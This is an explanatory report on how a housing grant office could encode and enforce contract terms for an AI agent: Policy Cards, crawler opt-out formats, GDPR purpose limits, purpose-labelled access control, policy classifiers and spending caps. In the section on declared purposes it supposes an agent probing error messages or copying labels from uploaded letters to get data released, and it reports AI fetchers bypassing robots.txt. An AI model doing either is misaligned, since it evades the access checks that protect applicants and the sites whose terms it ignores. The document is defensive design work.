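| `controls` | Rules about actions, with time-limited exceptions | An official decides any grant above 500 euros |
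| `obligations` | Actions that must follow under set conditions | Every decision letter explains how to appeal |
| `monitoring` | Events to log, warning thresholds, log retention | Each approval, with its amount |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Targets, and failures that trigger a review | A refusal that the agent entered itself |
| `change_management` | How the card may change | Who must approve a higher cap |
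| `assurance_mapping` | Links to frameworks such as the EU AI Act | The Act's rules on technical documentation |
| `references` | Related documents | The signed contract |

Each rule in `controls` names who is acting, what they are trying to do, to what, and under which condition. It then gives one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation, which means that a person must decide. The 500-euro cap looks like this:

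```json
{
  "id": "AR-GRANT-ESCALATE-CAP",
  "subject": "agent",
  "action": "approve_grant",
  "resource": "hardship_grant",
  "condition": "amount_eur > 500",
  "effect": "require_escalation"
}
```

An engineer can translate such a rule into a policy engine's language without much interpretation, though escalation may take extra work. Rego can return any value, but Cedar returns only allow or deny, so software using Cedar would have to refer the case to a person itself. The `obligations` section can hold the duty to tell applicants about appeals, but no section deals with the appeal itself.

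The format comes with a validator, a program that checks the file. It rejects a card that lacks a section, contains an undefined field, expires before it starts or uses an effect other than the three allowed. It also checks that the logged fields include the evidence the rules require. Every card must name at least one failure serious enough to trigger a review and require that logs be kept for at least the interval between reviews.

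These checks catch real drafting errors, but a card can pass them and still be wrong. In the schema excerpt that Mavračić prints, a condition is any string of text, so a typo that turns 500 into 5000 is still valid. A card would also satisfy the rule about logs if the grant office reviewed its logs every 14 days and deleted them after 14, even though applicants have 30 days to appeal and would often find the evidence gone.

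Mavračić's example of a bank's payment agent shows how easily a drafter can leave a gap. One printed rule allows payments of up to 2,000 to a familiar payee if the customer and device pass certain checks. Another sends suspicious payments to a supervisor, and a third blocks payments with serious warning signs. A payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee, with no warning signs, matches none of the three. A payment of 100 from an unexpected location can match both the rule that allows it and the rule that sends it to a supervisor. The full card may settle both cases elsewhere, but none of the validator's listed checks looks for gaps or overlaps, so the office would find them only by running test cases.

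A valid card also does not prove that the agent obeys it, because the validator checks only the card and not the agent's behavior. The bank's card sets a target of 1 percent for payment attempts that end in a breach of its policy. At 1,000 applications a month, the same rate would mean ten breaches a month at the grant office, even with a card that passes every check.

Preventing those breaches depends on what checks the agent's actions against the card. Mavračić describes gateways that test each action against the card before the action takes effect, and agents that read their own card and check themselves. A gateway enforces the card's rules, but for an agent that checks itself, the card is only a prompt instruction in JSON. The paper's banking, medical and defence examples show that people can write valid cards for very different jobs, but it doesn't measure how often agents follow them.

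### Terms addressed to AI crawlers

People have measured obedience for web crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines and AI companies. Three formats now compete to carry a website's terms to them. The table shows how a site might refuse AI training while remaining in search results:

| Format | The refusal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /` | Internet standard since 2022, in use since 1994 |
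| AI preferences | `train-ai=n, search=y` | Draft without consensus |
| Really Simple Licensing | `<prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>` | Version 1.0, finished in December 2025 |

A site uses robots.txt to allow or disallow named crawlers access to parts of the site. A site that objects to all AI training therefore has to name each company's training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) notes that robots.txt can't state a purpose or a price, or show whether a crawler calling itself GPTBot belongs to OpenAI.

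The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, set up a working group in January 2025 to let sites specify uses of their content rather than individual crawlers. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group expected to finish that September, but the final round of comments did not go as it had anticipated. The group's minutes record that it failed to reach consensus and removed disputed terms to get a smaller foundation.

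*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, draft of August 2026) defines only two uses, training generative models and search. Summaries don't count as search, so a site can't specifically refuse AI-written summaries. The syntax is also case-sensitive. If a site writes `Train-AI=n`, the capital letters make the line unreadable and the preference becomes "unknown", which each recipient may interpret as it likes. The draft warns that recipients may choose whether to follow a preference and that preferences are not a security mechanism.

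Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds payment terms. A publisher can permit a use on condition that the AI company subscribes or obtains a licence, and can point crawlers to these terms with a line in robots.txt. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Permissions In Entertainment* (2026) reports a claim that more than 1,500 publishers, brands and other organisations support RSL. Far fewer seem to use it. *RSL — License*, an undated count by the news media standards body IPTC, found the line in the robots.txt files of only 2 of 502 publishers. The count may miss some sites that use RSL, since they can announce their terms in other ways.

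RSL's supporters have since turned to ordinary contracts. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* describes a collective, newly renamed the Internet Licensing Collective, that charges AI companies a fee and divides it among publishers according to how each company uses their content. Yahoo pays because it signed an agreement. The RSL file may help the two sides find each other, but it provides no way to collect the fee.

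### How often crawlers comply

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, regularly publishes compliance figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier figure. For the fourth quarter, Digiday reported 30 percent from TollBit's data, but WIRED's article about the same quarter gave 13 percent. A gap that wide suggests the two outlets were describing different things.

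By the first half of 2026, the argument had moved to bots that fetch a page because a user asked a question. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026) reports from TollBit's data that about 15 percent of the page-fetchers identified on European sites reached disallowed pages. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly disallowed it. TollBit counts every visit to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User's visits because a person started them. Perplexity takes a similar position, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

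Academic studies are more favourable to the companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl (a public web archive) all respected robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises another study that found only moderate compliance and attributed some violations to impostors using the names of known bots.

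These findings are compatible if large companies' training crawlers mostly obey while user-triggered fetchers and impostors often don't. But some figures count requests, while others count bots or sites, so together they don't show a single trend. TollBit also benefits when publishers worry about bots. The safest conclusion is that companies obey more readily when they accept that a rule covers what they are doing. A grant agent's provider could likewise argue that a cap on "grants" doesn't cover "advance payments".

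Even counts of the sites that block AI crawlers can be wrong. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) first reported that 25.2 percent of leading websites with a readable policy blocked GPTBot. Four days later it cut the figure to 16.8 percent, because it had counted 715 sites that refused requests for their robots.txt files as blocking every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that meets such a refusal may treat the site as having no restrictions, which is probably the opposite of what many of those sites intended.

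Some sites no longer rely on crawlers to follow their terms voluntarily. In September 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, began blocking training crawlers and agents by default from pages with advertising on newly added sites. Chowdhury proposes a way for any site to enforce its terms on its own server. The site publishes its terms in a file, and each crawler signs its requests and states its purpose. The server then refuses requests that the terms don't allow, which takes less than a thousandth of a second per request. A signature proves who stated the purpose, but not that the statement is true. The server also can't control what happens to a page after delivery, so Chowdhury leaves that to audits and contracts. The same limit applies to the grant office when a bank statement leaves its systems.

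### What European courts count as machine-readable

A term can matter in court even if software does not act on it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy publicly available works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. Courts have had to decide which reservations meet that standard.

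In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court heard a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a dataset of images and captions for AI training. The website that hosted his photo stated in ordinary English that automated copying was prohibited. The court dismissed the claim under a separate exception for research, but suggested, without having to decide the point, that prose might count as machine-readable now that AI can understand it. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher court upheld the dismissal but found that the prose prohibition had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. It allowed a further appeal.

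The Amsterdam District Court considered robots.txt in October 2024, in a lawsuit by a group of publishers against a news-monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files excluded several named AI bots, including GPTBot, but not the service's own crawler. The court didn't accept this as a valid reservation against the service.

These are copyright rulings from lower and appellate courts, and a grant applicant couldn't rely on them directly, but they do suggest how to publish any term that might be disputed. A prose page may not be enough, particularly if the dispute concerns a date before software could reliably interpret it, and a list of named bots doesn't cover any others. The publisher should use an established format, describe the forbidden use itself and keep dated copies.

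### What the grant office should publish

The office could reasonably use a Policy Card for its caps and referral rules, since the three effects match its needs and the validator catches simple mistakes. ODRL with the Data Privacy Vocabulary is more precise for the ban on fraud scoring and immigration enforcement, but the effort is worthwhile only if other agencies that receive the files have software that reads it. Neither format has many users yet, so the office shouldn't expect outside software to find its terms unaided. It should link to them from the page where people apply for grants, next to a plain-language version.

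The versions need a common source. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 web domains in which robots.txt files and written terms of service often contradicted each other. Song's single specification would also help if the office generated both the published card and the policy engine's rules from it. Someone who has access to the payment records but isn't on the team that runs the agent should also compare them with the card from time to time, because the P3P researchers, who lacked inside access, could only check spelling.

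| Format | Who writes the terms | Who reads them | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | A website | The visitor's browser | Nothing automatic. The browser judged only the declared tokens. |
| ODRL with the Data Privacy Vocabulary | Whoever controls the data or other asset | Software built to evaluate ODRL | The terms can name a remedy, but another system or a person has to notice the breach and apply it. |
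| Responsible AI licence | The model's developer | People, and software that reads the licence's name | The developer may sue. The weights keep working. |
| Policy Card | The deployer's compliance staff | The validator, auditors, and a gateway or the agent | A gateway can stop the action. Without one, the logs may reveal it later. |
| robots.txt and AI preferences | A website | Crawlers and AI companies | Nothing automatic. The site can block the crawler or go to court. |
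| Really Simple Licensing | A publisher | Crawlers, AI companies and licensing bodies | Nothing automatic. The publisher can block access or pursue a claim. |

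## Writing the purpose limit

The grant office can publish its ban on fraud scoring and immigration enforcement in ODRL, but someone still has to establish what each request for an applicant's file is for. An official who opens a bank statement may be checking whether the applicant's wages cover the rent, which is part of her job, or looking for cash deposits because a colleague in the fraud unit asked her to. In both cases, the database receives the same query from the same account and returns the same page.

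The purpose of a query depends on what the official intends and what she does next, and the query contains neither. Drafters therefore have to pick something observable to stand in for purpose.

### What the law asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council, 2016), states the principle in Article 5(1)(b). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR took this wording from a 1995 directive. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), a body of the EU's data protection authorities, interpreted the directive's wording in an opinion. According to the opinion, a purpose is specified if its definition shows which processing it covers and which safeguards it needs. It is explicit if the organisation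 states it clearly. To be legitimate, it must also comply with the rest of the law, including the rules against discrimination.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the opinion's practical advice is to avoid generic descriptions such as "marketing" or "IT-security" and to break general purposes into smaller ones. For the grant office, "administering housing support" would be too broad. "Checking whether an applicant's income covers the rent" is better, and an engineer can also see from it which data the task needs.

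The rule on further use is much harder to code. The Working Party stresses that a different purpose isn't automatically incompatible, so someone has to assess it. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five criteria: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, notes that the list isn't exhaustive. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice added that the link must be concrete, coherent and sufficiently close, and that the new use must respect people's legitimate expectations. Applying that test takes human judgement, because two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a fraud unit's use of hardship files meets it.

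A contract can avoid much of this assessment by naming the forbidden uses, as the grant office's does. It can be stricter than the law, but it can't override a statute that compels disclosure. ICO's *Principle (b)*, the UK regulator's guidance, treats some reuse as compatible when the law authorises it to protect certain public interests and seeking new consent would be unreasonable. The contract should therefore specify what happens if the fraud unit demands files with legal authority. The office could require a written demand that cites the provision and have an official decide on each file, and the agent should never answer such a demand itself.

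EU law may soon offer less support. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 member states approved a new provision under which companies that use or train AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, whatever the purpose. The article relies heavily on noyb, a privacy group that opposes the change. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes the same negotiating position more mildly, as clarifying the lawful bases for processing while keeping safeguards. The European Parliament still has to negotiate the text. The GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so the grant office would gain little from the change, but its provider might gain a lot. This is a reason to write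 the ban into the contract rather than rely on the statute.

### Labels on data and requests

Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, turned purposes into labels that a database can compare. An organisation arranges its purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Each piece of data carries a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones, and each request carries the purpose it serves. A tree for the grant office might look like this:

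```
General
├── Grant assessment
│   ├── Income check
│   └── Payment
├── Fraud prevention
│   ├── Forgery check
│   └── Fraud scoring
└── Immigration enforcement
```

Suppose the label on a bank statement allows grant assessment and fraud prevention, and prohibits fraud scoring and immigration enforcement. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree, while prohibiting one also prohibits everything above and below it. A prohibition always overrides a permission. The database would release the statement for grant assessment, an income check, a payment or a forgery check. It would refuse a request for "fraud prevention" because that purpose includes fraud scoring.

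The calculation is simple, but people still get it wrong by hand. Byun and Li, in a journal article of the same title, work through an example that allows administration and direct marketing but prohibits direct marketing by email. They conclude that only administration and its two sub-purposes remain allowed, but their own formula also allows direct marketing by phone. A privacy officer who relied on the printed answer would believe that the system blocked marketing calls when it allowed them.

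Byun and Li also ask how the database learns the purpose of a request. The user can state it, the organisation can register each application for a single purpose, or the system can infer it from the user's role, the data and the time of day. They choose the first method and extend the database's query language, so that a request at the grant office would look like this:

```sql
SELECT bank_statement FROM applications
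WHERE id = 4711 FOR income_check
```

They acknowledge that relying on a stated purpose alone requires complete trust in the user, so the system also checks whether the user's role permits that purpose. Roles can carry conditions. For example, the system might accept "service update" only from marketing staff assigned to that task, between 9 am and 5 pm. For the grant office, the check would establish that the official is allowed to do income checks, but not that she is doing one.

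### Purpose as part of a plan

A purpose label doesn't specify when an action is for that purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The action doesn't have to succeed or be the only option. A doctor who sends a patient's record to a specialist does so for treatment even if the specialist finds nothing, or if an MRI scan might have worked as well. But the action has to contribute something. If the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis just as well without sending the record, sending it wasn't for treatment.

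They make this precise with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The model has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. Each purpose p has a reward function, r, which gives a number for how well an action in a given state serves that purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The value of a state under the best plan is then:

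```
V(s) = max over actions a of
       [ r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states) ]
```

An action can be for purpose p if it belongs to a plan that achieves this maximum and has no redundant steps.

Their example is a doctor who takes an X-ray at a hospital and also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. With probability 0.9 the image shows the problem and he can make a diagnosis at once, which is worth 12 for the purpose of treatment. With probability 0.1 he has to send the record to his practice, which reaches a diagnosis 80 percent of the time. If γ is 0.9 and the image already shows the problem, sending the record before making the diagnosis reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. No optimal plan for treatment includes that delay, so a log of that sequence proves that he didn't send the record for treatment alone. The proof depends on the model's assumption that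 a second opinion adds nothing.

To find out whether people understand "purpose" this way, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants read about a hospital that may share records with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treatment. In four versions of the story, a case worker shared a record with the sole goal of either treating the patient or cutting costs, and the specialist either succeeded or failed. After excluding 20 people who got more than one factual question wrong, the researchers had 187 responses:

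| Case worker's goal | Did the treatment succeed? | "The case worker obeyed the policy" | "The case worker did not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | No | 17% | 79% |

Most people judged by the plan and paid little attention to the result. The researchers acknowledge that the stories stated the goal outright, which may have prompted participants to think about plans. When the treatment happened to work, about a quarter still excused the case worker who only wanted to cut costs. Some readers of a contract that forbids using data "for fraud scoring" will likewise think that a good result justifies the use.

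### What a log can prove

An auditor can't see a plan, only the actions in a log. Under the method of Tschantz and colleagues, the auditor works out every sequence of actions that someone pursuing a given purpose might produce, then checks whether the log is among them. What this proves depends on how the drafter worded the rule:

| Rule | The log fits no plan for the named purpose | The log fits such a plan |
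|---|---|---|
| "Only for treatment" | Proves a breach | Proves nothing |
| "Not for profit" | Proves compliance | Proves nothing |

Now suppose the X-ray was unclear and the doctor sent the record to his own practice. We can't tell from that referral alone whether he wanted to treat the patient or wanted the fee, because he would have made it in either case.

Several cases may reveal more about a doctor's purpose than one. Tschantz and colleagues' claim that the same strategy is optimal for treatment and for profit doesn't follow from the rewards they print. A doctor who cared only about fees would also refer patients whose X-rays were clear, so he would refer all of his 100 patients, while an honest doctor would refer about 10. A greedy but cautious doctor could still avoid detection by referring only the patients for whom he has an excuse.

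The grant office's ban on fraud scoring is a "not for" rule, so a log can show that someone didn't break it but can't prove that someone did. The office should add an "only for" rule that lets staff open files only to decide applications and appeals, pay grants, or audit those decisions. If someone then opens a file eight months after the case closed, with no appeal or audit under way, the office can prove a breach because no plan for a permitted purpose would include opening that file.

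Tschantz and colleagues suggest using both kinds of rule to choose what to investigate. The auditor looks for logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one. An export of 1,000 bank statements to the fraud unit meets that test, but one statement opened in a current case doesn't, and investigating it would probably waste time. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs a log that records the state of the case as well as the action: whether the application was open, which papers had arrived and what happened next.

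The full method would be too much work for a housing office, because someone has to build the model and decide how much each outcome is worth. On a small laptop, one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states, and up to 70 minutes for one with 16,250. Faster computers would shorten the audits but not the work of building the model and valuing the outcomes. The method also assumes that people plan perfectly, so an official or an agent that needlessly opens the same payslip twice would appear to have broken an "only for" rule.

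The model can still help someone write simpler rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues considered a doctor with access to a regional store of medical records. The doctor could either read a stranger's record or spend the time studying medicine. If the stranger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming the next patient, reading the record would have to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would to be the better choice. A manager can turn that into a rule against opening a record unless the person is much more likely than average to seek care. The equivalent rule for the grant office is to keep a file closed unless its application or appeal is open.

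The clause forbids using information, but a person can use information without taking any distinctive action. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) extended their account to cover this in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, with a model in which the planner knows only part of the state. An auditor can then compare what someone did with what they would have done without the information, provided the log covers the later decision. The office's own log would not include a decision made in the fraud unit.

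### Four ways to encode the ban

The office can't run a full planning audit before each query, so it has to use rougher tests. Here is how four of them would apply to the ban on fraud scoring and immigration enforcement:

| Encoding | Catches | Misses | Blocks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose declared by the user | Staff whose role doesn't permit the purpose they state | Staff who state a permitted purpose and pursue another | A proper task missing from the list, such as answering an ombudsman |
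| Limits on tools, data fields and recipients | Bulk exports and transfers to the fraud unit, whatever the stated reason | Later use of facts that permitted staff have already seen | A forgery check that needs the original document when the system shows only totals |
| Verified identity or an approved use | Outsiders, and staff without approval | An approved person who does something else | A stand-in official whose approval hasn't arrived |
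| A classifier that reads requests against a written policy | Requests whose wording reveals a forbidden aim | Requests in neutral words, or split into harmless-looking steps | Proper requests that mention forgery or asylum |

Declaring a purpose takes little effort and leaves evidence. An official who writes "income check" on an export for the fraud unit has made a false record, which may be easier to prove than her motive. But the Article 29 Working Party warns that a stated purpose may differ from the one an organisation pursues. If an AI agent fills in the purpose itself, it may use error messages to find a label that gets the data released, or copy one from a letter an applicant uploaded. The office's case system should attach the label instead, based on the step the application has reached.

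In *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard develop this idea of tying purpose to a sequence of tasks. Tschantz and colleagues object that the approach leaves auditors to decide by intuition which sequences serve a purpose. That could be a serious weakness in a hospital, but a grant office with a short, fixed procedure could probably list its sequences in an afternoon.

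The second encoding avoids the question of motive altogether. A rule for the bank statement tool might read:

```yaml
tool: read_bank_statement
callers: [grant_agent, grant_official]
only_if: application.status in ["open", "under_appeal"]
fields: [month, total_income, rent_paid, closing_balance]
export: deny
```

The rule keeps cash deposits out of the agent's view and stops the agent from sending the file to anyone, without mentioning fraud or immigration. It is the strongest of the four against careless reuse, because the agent can't leak data it never receives. Its weakness is that some cases need more than the usual fields. If an applicant's income arrives in cash, the monthly total may be wrong, and an official has to be able to open the full statement. That official then knows about the deposits and could tell the fraud unit by phone.

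Approval by identity suits cases where the same request may be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. In cybersecurity, for example, a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same program. AI laboratories use approval by identity in trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers capabilities withheld from the public. The laboratory checks who the customer is and often what work they intend to do. It can then relax its filters for a security team without relaxing them for everyone.

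After a laboratory approves a customer, it still has to know what the customer is doing with its models. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* describes the dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons, while the department demanded unrestricted use for broadly defined defence operations. The customer's identity was known, and the parties disagreed only about the uses. The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud raised a similar problem.

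For the grant office, an approval should name a person, a task, the data and an end date. A university researcher might get six months of access to records without names, to study how long decisions take. Without an end date, the approval could last longer than the project, and the researcher could start a second study with data released for the first. Approval is also easier to get for people who already have the right documents. A charity with two employees may have as good a reason for access as a university, but fewer documents to prove it.

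### Classifiers that read the policy

The fourth encoding gives a language model the policy and asks whether a request complies with it. Unlike a keyword filter, the model may recognise that "rank these households by how likely they are to be lying" describes fraud scoring without using the term. *Policy-as-Prompt* describes such a system for AI agents. The system reads design documents, code and a list of risk controls, and organises the rules into a tree that links each rule to its source. It then turns the tree into prompts for small classifiers that check the agent as it runs. People review the results, and the system logs the reasons for each decision.

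According to its developers, the system reduced the risk from prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), blocked requests outside the agent's scope and limited toxic output. For its own clause, the grant office would also need to know what share of forbidden requests the classifier catches and what share of proper requests it wrongly flags. Rates from another deployment wouldn't transfer reliably, because they depend on how the policy is worded and what people normally ask for.

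The request "List households whose deposits exceed their declared income" could be an ordinary income check if it concerns an open application, but it is probably fraud scoring if it covers everyone who received a grant last year. The classifier therefore needs to know who is asking, about whom, which data they want, who will receive the data and under what conditions. Privacy scholars call this approach contextual integrity, after the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory, which judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. An applicant who gives a bank statement to a housing official expects the official to read it, but doesn't expect the immigration authority to.

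A model that judges context will also inherit disagreements between people. In the survey by Tschantz and colleagues, 24 percent accepted sharing that served only to cut costs, although the story stated the motive. The grant office's reviewers will usually have to guess the motive, so they may disagree more often. The office should have two officials independently label the same requests before it tests a classifier. If they disagree on one request in ten, 99 percent accuracy on one official's labels mainly measures agreement with that official rather than correct application of the clause.

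Wrong flags may also fall mostly on the people the clause is meant to protect. A refugee's letter is more likely than other letters to mention asylum, a residence permit or the immigration authority. If the classifier treats those words as signs of immigration enforcement, it will delay refugees' rent money more often than other applicants'. The office should compare the rate of wrong flags for such applications with the rate for the rest.

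### How many flags are right

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly wrong flags when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are off-purpose. The classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

```
True flags:    95% of   1,000 =   950
False flags:    1% of 999,000 = 9,990
Share right:   950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%
```

So about 1 flag in 12 is correct, and 50 off-purpose requests get through. If the system blocked every flagged request, it would stop more than ten proper requests for each off-purpose one. Having people review each flag for five minutes would take about 910 hours.

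The table shows which changes would help:

| Change | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| The classifier catches every off-purpose request | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Other limits first stop 900 of the 1,000 off-purpose requests | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| It reads only 20,000 risky requests, which include 800 off-purpose ones | 760 | 192 | 79.8% |

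Catching more forbidden requests barely changes the share, while reducing wrong flags changes it a great deal. The fourth row shows an office where limits on fields and recipients already stop most misuse. Nearly every remaining flag there will be wrong, and reviewers may start to dismiss flags without reading them.

The last row suggests that the office would do better to run the classifier only on free-text searches, exports and requests that cover many applicants. The classifier would then never examine the other 200 off-purpose requests. The calculation also assumes that the classifier makes no more mistakes on the harder requests it does examine than on ordinary ones, which is optimistic.

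The grant office handles far fewer requests. If each of its 1,000 monthly applications led to 20 requests for data, the original rates would produce about 19 true flags and 200 false ones a month, or roughly ten flags per working day, which one official could review. A flag should therefore hold an export until someone has reviewed it, but it shouldn't stop an ordinary income check or count as evidence against the official who made the request. The right of appeal should let applicants challenge payment delays caused by wrong flags.

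A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one off-purpose request, far too few to measure the share the classifier catches. The office therefore has to write its own off-purpose test requests, in varied wording, ideally with help from someone who knows how a fraud unit works. If the classifier catches 190 of 200 such tests, the true rate is probably between 91 and 97 percent, at least for misuse that resembles the tests.

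A random sample works better for measuring wrong flags, but 1,000 requests are still not enough. If the classifier flagged 10 of 1,000 proper requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. In the example with a million requests, 1 flag in 6 would be right at the lower rate and 1 in 20 at the higher rate.

### A better version of the clause

The office could replace its one-line ban with three sentences that match what software and auditors can check:

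> Staff, the agent and the provider may use applicants' files only to decide applications and appeals, pay grants, and audit those decisions. Nobody may use the files, or anything derived from them, to rate people by their likelihood of fraud or to enforce immigration law. Checking whether a submitted document is genuine does not count as such a rating. If a law compels disclosure, the head of the office decides on each file and records the legal provision, the recipient and the data disclosed.

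An engineer can turn the first sentence into rules about case status, tools, fields and recipients. The second sentence covers derived data because a list of applicants with unexplained deposits could do as much harm as the statements. It also keeps a classifier or a cautious official from blocking the forgery check by treating every mention of fraud as forbidden. Only a person can apply the third sentence, but the case system can block a file's release until the head of the office has filled in all three entries.

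## Setting caps that hold

A cap is the easiest clause to enforce because the payment gateway usually has both the amount and the limit before any money moves.

Caps still fail when one of the two numbers is out of date or doesn't exist yet. Even a cap that is never exceeded can limit the wrong quantity.

### What to cap, and over what period

The table lists five quantities that the grant office could cap. The euro figures are its contract terms, and the others are plausible additions.

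| Quantity | Possible cap | When software learns the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 500 euros per grant, 60,000 a month | Before the payment |
| Tokens | 2,000,000 a day | After each call to the model returns |
| Tool calls | 100 per application | Before each call |
| Time | 10 minutes of the agent's work per application | Continuously, though a call already under way may run over |
| People affected | Letters to 60 applicants a day | Before sending, if the request lists the recipients |

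A cap on one quantity rarely limits another. A limit on tool calls doesn't limit how many people get a wrong letter, because one call to a mailing tool can send it to all 1,000 of a month's applicants. A time limit should exclude the days the agent spends waiting for an applicant to find a payslip, or the agent's time will run out during the wait.

The office can apply a cap to each action, each case, each day or the whole contract. The 500-euro limit prevents a single large mistake, and a limit per household stops the agent from splitting a large grant in two. A daily limit gives officials time to notice a fault. If the agent started approving every application on a Friday evening, it could pay out 120 wrong grants by Monday under the monthly cap alone. A daily cap of 3,000 euros, which is the monthly 60,000 spread over 20 working days, would limit it to 18 grants from Friday to Sunday.

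Drafters also have to decide when a cap resets. If the monthly cap resets at midnight on 31 March, the agent can pay 60,000 euros that evening and another 60,000 the next morning. A cap on any 30 consecutive days would prevent this, but it is harder to explain to an applicant who asks when there will be money again.

Ye and Tan describe a research system without such limits, in which two of the four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025. They continued for eleven days, until the engineers received a bill for $47,000. That is about $4,300 a day, so a daily cap of $100 would have kept the total to about $1,100.

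### A contract in seven parts

Ye and Tan's Agent Contract puts such limits in one structure with the rest of the task. Here is how the grant office might fill in its seven parts for a single application:

| Part | Grant office |
|---|---|
| I, inputs | The application form and supporting documents |
| O, outputs | An approved amount or a referral to an official, in a fixed format |
| S, skills | Check documents, request papers, approve grants |
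| R, resources | 36,000 tokens and 500 euros |
| T, time | A starting time and a duration of 10 minutes |
| Φ, success criteria | All documents read, amount correct, letter sent |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Budget used up, time over, cancelled, or an error the agent can't recover from |

Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract counts as fulfilled if the weights of the criteria the agent has met add up to at least a set threshold. This is risky for essential criteria. If the three criteria above had weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the threshold were 0.7, an agent that read every document and sent a letter with the wrong amount would have fulfilled its contract.

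An active contract is supposed to reach exactly one of the four end states, but two of them overlap. Ye and Tan define "violated" as a breach of a resource or time limit before the agent succeeds, and "expired" as running past the permitted duration. A run that takes too long therefore fits both definitions. Their formal condition for "violated" tests only resources, which contradicts their description. An office that charges the provider a penalty for violations would first need to decide whether a late run counts as one.

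The other flaw is that spending exactly the limit counts as both compliance and violation. A contract complies with its budget while spending is less than or equal to the limit, but terminates as violated once spending is greater than or equal to it. If the monthly cap is 60,000 euros and the 120th grant of 500 euros brings the total to exactly that amount, the contract terminates even though the agent has stayed within budget.

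Testing past spending also lets the final payment through too easily. With 59,900 euros spent, the total is still below the cap, so a grant of 500 would bring it to 60,400. The office should test the total that the payment would produce:

```python
if spent + amount > cap:
    refer("official")
```

With this rule, the agent can spend exactly 60,000 euros, and the next request goes to an official.

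### Six workers and one balance

Even the correct test fails if several copies of the agent run it at once. Suppose 900 euros remain in the month's budget, and six workers are each about to approve a grant of 500. All six read the balance before any of them pays. Each sees that 500 is less than 900 and goes ahead:

```
Paid:          6 × 500 = 3,000
Over the cap:  3,000 − 900 = 2,100
```

Every worker applied the rule correctly to a balance that was about to change. Programmers call this a race condition. Faster checks make it rarer but don't remove it.

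The remedy is to reserve the money before acting. The database checks the balance and sets the amount aside in one step that no other worker can interrupt:

```sql
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 500
WHERE month = '2026-03'
  AND paid + reserved + 500 <= 60000;
```

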